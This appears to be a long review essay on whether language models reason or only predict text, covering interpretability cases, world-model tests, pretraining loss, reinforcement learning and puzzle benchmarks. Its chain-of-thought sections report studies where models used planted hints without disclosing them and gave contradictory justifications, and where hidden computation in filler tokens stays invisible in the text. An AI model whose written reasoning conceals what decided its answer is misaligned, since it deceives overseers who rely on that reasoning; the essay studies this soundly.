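In one test, the model had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it began the second line. When the team suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". Although the model outputs one token at a time, in this test a word it had not yet written influenced the words before it.

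The team also prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model could answer Austin by association alone, since the names Dallas and Austin often appear together. The team found features for Texas active as an intermediate step, and when they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin active at the same time. For this prompt, the model used both a two-step lookup and the sort of association that sceptics describe.

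To add 36 and 59, the model used one group of features to estimate the rough size of the answer. Another group determined the last digit, using the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. This mismatch makes sense because the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to add by whatever method got the digits right.

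These cases are strong evidence against the theory that the model only tracks which words follow which, but they don't show how much of its behaviour works this way. The team reported finding a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the features left some of the model's activity unexplained.

### Orbits, street maps and local rules

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts well has also learned the underlying law. Kepler could describe the paths of the planets accurately, but Newton found the force that produces those paths, and his law also covers tides and falling apples. The researchers trained a network on the positions of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it became very accurate at predicting where each planet would go next. They then tested whether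 it had learned Newton's law.

To test whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, the researchers trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. A network that had learned the law should need only a few examples, but this one predicted the forces badly. The researchers then used a program to search for a short formula that matched the network's predictions. The true force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program returned nonsensical formulas that differed between samples of solar systems. General-purpose language models given examples in a prompt also failed to recover the law, although they can recite it.

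This is a direct counterexample to the claim that a model that predicts extremely well must have learned the cause of what it predicts. It is weaker evidence about large language models in general, because the main network trained on coordinates alone and did not need to represent a force to predict the next position on a regular orbit.

Vafa and colleagues also applied their test to networks trained on Othello. When these networks learned a new task from a few examples, they tended to treat boards with the same legal next moves alike, even when the discs were in different places. This test measured whether a network relies on the board when it learns something new, whereas the earlier experiments tested whether someone could read and edit the board inside the network. A network can pass one of these tests and fail the other, so the claim that it "has a world model" is too vague for either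 test to settle.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in 2024 in a network trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. The network almost always gave legal turns, but the street map implied by its routes contained streets that could not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

Other researchers have looked for the mechanism behind such failures. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that an Othello network worked out the state of the board from many separate rules, each covering a small part of it. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found something similar for addition in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. The language models they studied relied on a collection of neurons that each responded to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range, rather than on a general procedure.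 The models produced the correct answer when enough of these neurons supported it. Anthropic's diagram of 36 + 59 looks fairly similar.

A collection of local rules can still represent the world. In Othello, the rules together give the network a nearly correct representation of the board. But a collection of rules may fail on kinds of input that were rare in the training data, whereas a general procedure for addition works on any pair of numbers.

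Keller and Eisenmann describe a gap of this kind in what models have learned about people. In a standard test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 passed this test but often failed when the bag was transparent. Pi and colleagues found in 2025 that models made many such errors because they failed to infer that a person can see through a transparent bag. Many of the errors disappeared when the researchers stated this explicitly, so the models could represent a belief but lacked a fact about bags that people learn by looking at them.

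### A test with invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tried to separate meaning from word statistics without looking inside the models. They described made-up languages in plain English and asked models to use them, giving no examples of correct answers. They chose rules that make the correct answer very improbable as ordinary text, so a model that follows them can't be relying on familiar word patterns.

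The sample was four models, one of them in two modes: GPT-4o, Qwen3 with and without its chain of thought, OLMo 2 and Llama 3. Each produced 50 answers to each of seven prompts. Three of the prompts concerned stories. One asked for an ordinary story. Another listed pairs of letters that are rare in English but still asked for an ordinary story. The last presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a language and asked for a story in it. If models merely echo what is in the prompt, the rare pairs should turn up about equally often in both cases where the prompt lists them. They didn't, as the median share of rare pairs in the stories shows:

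| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, ordinary story requested | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen3 with chain of thought | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |

Two other prompts told the model to add an irrelevant second verb, with the ending "-qw", after each main verb. When the prompt also said that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, every model chose less similar pairs. This is harder to explain as echoing, because the instruction describes how the verbs' meanings should relate without giving particular words to use.

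The translation tasks were much harder, with 15 or more rules to apply at once. In one, "-qw" marked the past tense in the first language and the future tense in the second, so copying an ending gave the wrong tense. In the most difficult task, the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3 with its chain of thought had a median score of 0.65 and occasionally matched the answer key exactly. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored zero.

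Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the strong parrot hypothesis is false. They define it as the claim that surface patterns explain everything a model does, and the evidence against that version is good. They searched eight large training collections for 19 telltale strings from their materials and found only one, in unrelated contexts. But the study does not rule out weaker forms of scepticism. The researchers say they have not demonstrated reasoning, and they accept that all of this could be called pattern matching if patterns may be abstract enough.

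The study also provides less evidence about *predicting text* than its title suggests. Llama 3, the only model in the sample not further trained to follow instructions, gave the weakest results. Its use of rare letter pairs in the new language was not reliably higher than when the prompt merely listed them. Pretraining may not have given it the ability, or it may have had the ability but continued the prompt as text instead of treating it as a request. Because the experiment examined only outputs, it can't distinguish between these explanations. The published results are also the first of two parts, and a copying error left one prompt with fewer variants than the researchers intended.

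### Why prediction loss now counts as evidence of ability

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed measuring models' intelligence by how well they predict the next token, the same task that sceptics cite as a reason to doubt them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues, much as Sutskever did, that other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of data. He published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which it had held out of training.

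OpenAI calls the loss "log-perplexity". DoNews' *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (2026), a Chinese article on the announcement, explains perplexity as roughly the number of equally likely options between which the model is choosing at each token. Converting the published figures gives:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely options | Bits needed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 1.43 |
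| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 1.31 |
| A later, unnamed model | 0.76 | 2.1 | 1.10 |

Small differences in loss accumulate over a text. A model with a loss of 0.76 assigns a typical 100-token passage about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 did.

Loss has some advantages over a benchmark as evidence of ability. Nobody can game it by practising a question format, it has no 100% ceiling, and when it is measured on held-out private code, that code is unlikely to be in the training data. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka stresses that loss measures prediction, not success at tasks, but in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) he finds it fascinating how well it tracks performance in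 practice. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI links a loss of about 0.76 to its groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated the trend for the evaluation group METR. Across OpenAI's models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because they are power laws. Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by the same percentage, so the absolute drop gets smaller as the loss falls.

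The factor of seven depends a good deal on how flat the earlier period was. If loss had been falling by 0.04 a year before 2026, the new rate would be only about four times as fast. Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's own range as four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. OpenAI's earlier period was very flat. A mundane explanation, from the forum post *gw's Shortform* (2026), is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Anthropic's figures fit this fairly well. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years before.

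The measurements are also open to doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI used little held-out data and may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict individually, so changing the tokenizer can change the loss per token. These problems don't disprove the acceleration, and according to the same article it is unlikely to be a measurement artefact.

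### What a lower loss leaves out

Loss measures the model after pretraining, so it doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds. Lorica points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, also had similar losses, so loss alone would not have shown most of OpenAI's progress over those years.

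Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much reasoning models with public parameters improve without getting better at predicting text. Among models with equal loss, capability scores rose about half as fast as they did at the frontier of such models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' private models.

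Capability indices also show no jump in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long output, and that improvement in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. If they are right, this skill accounted for much of the earlier progress, which is why the indices kept rising while loss was flat.

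Average loss can also hide what a model is learning, so two models with the same loss could have different skills. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026) split the loss into parts and grouped training examples whose loss changed together. The overall loss curve was smooth for most of training, but the model made sudden gains on particular kinds of example, including certain steps in arithmetic.

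A low loss also doesn't identify the mechanism, since the network that predicted orbits almost perfectly had not learned the law of gravity. There is no established way to tell from a model's loss which abilities it has. OpenAI could link its mathematical results to a loss of 0.76 only after it had the results. When the chart appeared, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would emerge at which loss.

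## Whether a model's written reasoning produces its answers

A reasoning model's chain of thought seems to give a much more direct view of how the model works than its loss does. The model writes pages that read like someone working through a problem, then gives an answer that follows from them. It is natural to conclude that the pages show how it got there, but that conclusion combines three claims:

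1. Writing out steps makes the answers more accurate.
2. The steps cause the answer, so changing them would change it.
3. The steps truthfully describe the computation inside the network.

Few people dispute that models answer more accurately when they write out their reasoning steps. But a model can benefit from writing steps without relying on their content, and it can misdescribe its method, as Claude did when it explained how it had added 36 and 59. Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that the technique works, but that the text doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model and that much of it can be removed without harm.

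### Training on the wrong reasoning

Pages of ordinary English are hard to check for errors, so Kambhampati's group used a task in which a program can check every step. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some networks learned from mazes paired only with a correct path. Others were also given a log of the squares that A*, a standard search algorithm, considered while finding that path. A third set was given shuffled logs, so that each maze came with the log of a different maze. Every network trained on 500,000 examples, and those given logs had to write their own before answering.

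The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes for which each network found a valid path. All three trained only on mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm.

| Test mazes | Trained without logs | Trained on correct logs | Trained on shuffled logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson's algorithm | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Kruskal's algorithm | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| Depth-first search | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
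| Cave-like mazes | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |

Training on logs raised accuracy on familiar mazes about eightfold, whether or not the logs were related to the maze. When the researchers generated the training mazes a different way, models trained on shuffled logs scored higher than those trained on unshuffled logs on all five test sets, in one case by 95% to 62%. Accuracy fell slightly when only some of the logs were shuffled, which suggests that consistency in the logs matters more than correctness.

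Reinforcement learning didn't make the logs valid more often either. In one network trained on correct logs, it raised accuracy from 56% to 89%, while the share of valid logs fell from 81% to 43%. The reward depended only on the path, so training didn't penalize invalid logs.

The experiment shows that intermediate text can help without being about the problem, but not that a network trained on *correct* logs ignores them. Training on shuffled logs teaches a network to disregard their content, while training on correct logs encourages the network to use it. On familiar mazes, 98% of the correct paths from the network trained on correct logs came after a valid log. The test was also strict, since one illegal entry invalidated a log of thousands of tokens. The networks were small, though Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results after training an existing 8-billion-parameter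 language model on the same task.

### Dots in place of steps

One reason irrelevant text might help is that each extra token gives the network more computation before it has to answer. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* with text that had no content. In one task, a network receives a list of two-digit codes and must say whether any three of them have first digits that add up to a multiple of 10 and second digits that do too. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, and so do the second digits. A network with 34 million parameters could not solve long lists when it had to answer at once, but it reached 100% accuracy when it first produced a row of dots.

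The network's internal activity can differ from dot to dot, even though the dots all look the same. It can add one pair of codes at one dot and another pair at the next, then look for a third code that completes either sum. The network learned to do this only after training on examples that spelled out the pairwise sums in a suitable order. It did not learn it from more natural worked examples, in which each step depended on earlier results. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better on ordinary tests when given dots.

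Dots also can't replace every kind of written step. The network can feed a written result back into its bottom layer, but a result computed in the top layer at one dot can't get there, because the next input is just another dot. If each step of a problem depends on the result of the one before, and there are more steps than the layers can handle in a single pass, the written tokens have to carry those results, though not necessarily in readable English. This limits how far findings about dots generalise to long proofs or programs.

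By 2026 some large models could use meaningless filler to answer more accurately, without any training for it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two models with public parameters, on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", with dots or a counting sequence inserted before the answer. DeepSeek V3 improved from 54% to 72% on these sums and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. Kimi K2 improved from 18% to 36% on the equations. Another large model, Qwen 3, gained a little on one task and nothing on addition.

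Brauer and colleagues could also read much of the hidden work. They translated the internal activity at each dot into the tokens it most resembled and gave the list to a language model to interpret. The language model recovered intermediate values, such as Mozart's age, in 82% to 94% of cases. When they copied the activity at the dots from one question into another, the first question's answer typically rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second question, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The dots therefore held information that affected the answer but was not visible in the text.

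The same method gives some support for trusting a model's written steps. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its working for the equations, each intermediate value appeared in its internal activity just before the model wrote it down, so in this simple case the text roughly followed the computation.

### Which steps affect the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether individual steps in ordinary chains of thought affect a model's answer. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, they slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately after it, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps also changed, then averaged the two shifts. For example, if changing a step lowers the probability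 from 90% to 60% with the earlier steps intact and from 20% to 10% with them changed, the step scores 0.20, the average of 0.30 and 0.10.

Many steps scored 0.005 or less, so changing them moved the probability by at most half a percentage point on average. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, such steps made up nearly 60% of those from Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues call these steps "decorative". In some, the model appeared to check its own work. In one test, the model wrote a correct check but still gave a wrong answer based on altered earlier steps.

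Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the lower-scoring half of its reasoning steps was deleted, but its accuracy fell quickly when the highest-scoring steps were deleted. This suggests that its answers depended heavily on part of the written reasoning and that much of the text was unnecessary. Further training a smaller Nemotron model on reasoning shortened this way cut its average reasoning length on MATH from 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%.

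The scores probably understate the importance of early steps. Setting up an equation may have little effect on an answer the model must give immediately, but it can shape everything the model would have written next. Later steps scored higher on average, which fits this explanation. The researchers describe the method as approximate and say it may miss some causal pathways. Their work also mostly covers mathematics, where changing a number is an easy way to damage a step.

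### Whether the text is truthful

A model's written reasoning can affect its answer and still omit what decided it. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026), a follow-up on 12 models with public parameters, cites the same figures.

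In a similar test, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary DeepSeek model. Reasoning training seems to have made such disclosures much more common. But DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in another study, so these percentages depend a good deal on the choice of hints and questions. They don't measure the share of a model's reasoning that is honest.

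The problem also occurs without artificial, planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models sometimes give the same answer to two opposite questions. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", with a different plausible justification each time. Reasoning models did this less often than other models, but still did it.

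In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, presented in 2026, Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test confuses an incomplete account with a false one. Any short text about a huge computation has to leave things out. In some models, more than half of the chains that the hint test had flagged counted as faithful by other measures. This is a good reason not to call every omission a deception. But leaving out the hint still matters, because someone who reads a chain to find out why the model chose an answer needs to know about it.

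### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati's hypothesis that models loosely recombine patterns from their training data accounts for many of these results. On this view, the chain of thought is text that makes a right answer a more likely continuation, rather than a description of a procedure. People similarly mumble related words to jog their memory. He also argues that, given how developers train language models, an accurate step-by-step account would be harder for a model to produce than a guess at the solution.

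Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper against calling this text "thinking", suggest treating it as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. For a task T, there may be some extra text A such that

P(the model solves T, given T and A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

This inequality can hold even when A makes no sense to a person, so the hypothesis predicts that unreadable or irrelevant text can help. The shuffled logs fit that prediction. Kambhampati and colleagues also report that an early version of DeepSeek-R1 mixed English and Chinese in its chains, and became less accurate when DeepSeek retrained it to write more readably.

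The hypothesis also predicts that success will depend on how well the training examples cover a problem. Models should do well at mathematics and programming, because checkers can supply huge numbers of verified examples. They should do badly on problems that need longer chains than the training covered, because they haven't learned an algorithm that works at any length. In a further maze experiment, a network trained on logs of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 68% of new mazes in that range, 35% of mazes that needed 3,500 to 4,000 tokens, and 16% of those that needed 4,000 to 4,500. Kambhampati believes that Apple's 2025 paper "The Illusion of Thinking" exposed the same limit in commercial models.

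A decline on longer problems is weak evidence for retrieval, since a system that had learned the right algorithm but made occasional mistakes would also do worse. Stronger evidence comes from a network trained on complicated mazes, which failed on grids with no maze, where the path is trivial. It often kept writing until it ran out of space, while A* would finish almost immediately. But unless the approximate retrieval hypothesis specifies how far a problem can be from the training examples before retrieval stops working, almost any success can count as a looser recombination of them. Kambhampati himself doesn't regard the question as settled.

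### Old models and hidden chains

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were "wrong". He attributed them to a peculiarity in how an earlier generation of models had been trained, and said that OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem.

That reply is reasonable when a paper is about what models fail to do, because a newer model may succeed. It is weaker against the experiments on written steps. The maze study shows what can happen when a network of this kind, old or new, trains on intermediate text. Zhao and colleagues found large numbers of decorative steps in models from 2026. The ability to compute while writing meaningless dots seems to have appeared as models improved, so in that respect newer models need their visible text less than older ones did.

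Outside researchers can't settle the matter by testing OpenAI's models. When asked how one of them had solved the unit distance problem, a well-known question in geometry, Bubeck said that the company had released the chain of thought. It had actually released a "rewritten summary" that two human experts produced with Codex, another OpenAI model. OpenAI has not published raw chains of thought since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the same policy. A test like the one from Northeastern and Berkeley requires the original text, a way to alter it and run the model again, and the probabilities of the answers. Without these, outsiders can't check Bubeck's statement that the model reasons like a human or Kambhampati's that it probably doesn't.

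Publishing summaries may also give readers too much confidence. In an experiment that Kambhampati and colleagues describe, people who saw a chain of thought or a summary of one became more likely to accept the model's answer, including when it was wrong.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning might give a model new abilities, or it might only make the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. In the second case, the abilities came from learning to predict text, which would fit the next-token prediction account.

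Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Most of the mathematics tests used versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original "base" models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

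Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models more efficient at finding solutions they could already reach, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest elementary-school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of them. On two competition problems, they found that the base model was already quite likely to write the trained model's answers. By contrast, training a small model on solutions written by a stronger one improved the small model's results no matter how many attempts it was allowed.

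An example with invented numbers shows how two pass@k curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems on 5% of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, its success rate rises to 50% on 97 of them and falls to zero on the other three. If attempts are independent, the expected percentage of problems solved is

Base model: 100 × (1 − 0.95^k)

Trained model: 97 × (1 − 0.5^k)

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
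|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 48.5% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 96.9% |
| 30 | 78.5% | 97.0% |
| 69 | 97.1% | 97.0% |
| 200 | 100.0% | 97.0% |

The base model overtakes the trained model at 69 attempts, although the trained model is ten times as likely to solve 97 of the 100 problems on any single attempt. When the base model overtakes the trained one this way, it shows that training made some solutions harder to reach. It does not show that training made the model worse at hard problems in general, or that training added nothing.

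The published crossings are also less certain than they look. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) re-tested nine public models at the usual limits on answer length. Only one had a statistically supported crossing, and it lost that support after a correction for the number of tests. The length limit can also change the result, because an attempt that runs out of tokens counts as wrong and base models tend to write longer answers. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of tokens on 31% of its attempts, compared with 12% for its trained version. On the same 1,000 problems, this pair showed no crossing at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000.

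Some crossings are real, though. On 1,060 new competition problems with the longest limit, two trained 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base model at between 11 and 63 attempts. For two 7-billion-parameter models, the results didn't support a loss at up to 128 attempts. One of the models that fell behind was ProRL, whose developers had argued that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve.

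Yang found that the losses came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which a trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. The base model solved each of two problems from a 2024 competition in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On most of the problems with a repeated wrong answer, the trained model still failed when given the beginning of a correct solution, up to 4,096 tokens long.

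The way the training samples attempts helps explain this. In their own training runs, Yue and colleagues usually drew eight attempts per problem. If a base model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a group of eight contains a correct attempt about 8% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training can commit the model to a wrong approach before the model has sampled the rare right one. If the model never solves a problem, there is no successful attempt to reward, so *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum to take models beyond that limit.

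There is also direct evidence of gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and some became solvable during reinforcement learning. These gains didn't show in the total number of problems solved because the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others. But 256 failures don't prove inability. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of solving a problem in 256, so training may have made a very rare success more common.

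At such low probabilities, amplifying an old ability is hard to distinguish from adding a new one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves single steps, which brings long solutions within reach that previously were not. If a problem needs 50 correct steps in a row, a model with 80% accuracy per step solves it about once in 70,000 attempts. At 98% accuracy, it solves the problem on 36% of attempts. For anyone using the model, this is a new ability, even though the model could already do each step.

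The disagreement continued into late 2026. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain at one attempt brings some loss at many attempts. In Yang's controlled runs, four versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each trained by reinforcement learning, fell behind their base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. The 7-billion-parameter results show that a loss may not be detectable at 128 attempts, though a small one could still appear with more. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods, and suggested that training on a larger scale, or letting models interact with an environment over many turns, might produce abilities the base model lacks.

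## Tests that change familiar problems to separate reasoning from recall

Anyone who can use a model can change a problem and check whether the model still gets the right answer, whereas few outsiders can read a leading model's raw chain of thought. If the model has learned a procedure, changes that don't affect the procedure shouldn't make it less accurate. Someone who can multiply 17 by 24 can do it whether the numbers count apples or bricks. If the model is recombining examples it has seen, it should do worse on versions that look different from those examples.

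Psychologists ran tests like this on animals long before computers existed. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell brings up Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions they couldn't answer themselves, the horse usually failed, because he had been reacting to small movements of the questioner's body. The arithmetic was the same whoever asked the question, so Pfungst could conclude that Hans wasn't doing it.

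### What a drop in accuracy can mean

Applied to language models, the argument is:

1. A model that follows a general procedure will do equally well on versions of a problem that differ only in irrelevant details.
2. A model that relies on patterns from its training data will do worse on unfamiliar versions.
3. So if accuracy falls when only irrelevant details change, the model was relying on patterns.

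A lower score on the changed problems doesn't show that a model relied on recall unless other causes have been ruled out. The new version may need a longer answer than the model's output limit allows, or it may contain a mistake that makes it unsolvable. It may also be harder for anyone, because the numbers are larger, for example. A longer task also gives anyone more chances to slip, even if they follow the right procedure.

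Testing people on the same problems helps show whether the changed versions are simply harder. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% when researchers rewrite a set of problems. If people's accuracy falls only from 90% to 88%, the rewriting probably removed something the model relied on. If people also fall to 70%, the new problems may just be harder. A model that does well on the new versions may still be relying on recall, because its training data may have covered them.

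If the next-token prediction account is right, models should be more accurate when a problem's wording, notation and answer are common in text, and they should fail when it is much longer than the examples they trained on. On the transformative account, these effects should be small, or at least shrink as models improve. Kambhampati's weaker version of the next-token account is compatible with a lot of improvement. According to Quanta Magazine, he calls the longest chain of steps a model can follow its "inference horizon", and more training can extend that horizon without removing it.

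### Early results on ciphers and word problems

"Embers of Autoregression" (R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's accuracy depends on how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text. In one task, GPT-4 had to decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter a fixed distance along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for any message, but GPT-4 got 51% right when the decoded sentence was probable and 13% when it was improbable. The next-token account predicts this difference. In a 2024 follow-up, the same group found that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did much better overall but was still more accurate when the answer was probable text.

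*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned elementary-school word problems into templates so that the names and numbers could be changed. The tested models became less accurate when only the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy far more, by up to 65%, although the drop was much smaller for an early version of o1. In one problem, someone picks kiwis over three days and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Children also make this kind of mistake with word problems, so the error alone doesn't show that the models lacked a procedure for addition.

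### Apple's four puzzles

Four of the GSM-Symbolic researchers also worked on *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a much more widely discussed Apple study. It first compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 problems from the AIME, a competition for American high-school students that sets new problems every year. People scored higher on the 2025 problems, which suggests that those problems were easier, but models scored lower. One explanation is contamination, since the 2024 problems had been public for longer when developers trained the models.

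The researchers then turned to puzzles that they could make harder in small steps without changing the rules:

| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Make n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents over a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
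| Blocks World | Restack n blocks in a given order | Roughly proportional to n |

Each model got 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The models couldn't run code, and a simulator checked every move. The main comparisons were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base.

On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but neither kind solved any of the hardest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight discs. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of its attempts with eight discs and almost none with nine.

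As the models approached the point of collapse, they also began to write shorter chains of thought, even though the puzzles were getting harder and most of their budget was unused. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues took it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how far extra reasoning can help.

"The Illusion of Thinking" also tested models with a solution algorithm in the prompt, and their accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This seems to rule out the explanation that the models failed only because they couldn't find the method. The evidence is stronger for the Tower of Hanoi than for Checker Jumping, because the Checker Jumping algorithm tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so a model executing it still has to search.

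The pattern of errors gives the recall explanation some support. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves. It failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, and could go wrong as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. But familiarity may not be the cause, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while River Crossing requires a search for a safe combination of passengers.

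Comparing Tower of Hanoi puzzles of different sizes avoids this problem. Claude sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but failed before the 50th with twelve. The shortest solution for twelve discs starts by moving the top ten to the target peg, so its first 1,023 moves are exactly the ten-disc solution. A solver that followed the procedure consistently should not fail earlier with twelve discs, although with 25 attempts per size some of the difference could be chance.

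In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), Gary Marcus took the study as further evidence that even reasoning models can't reliably reason about problems unlike those they were trained on.

### How many moves fit in the token budget

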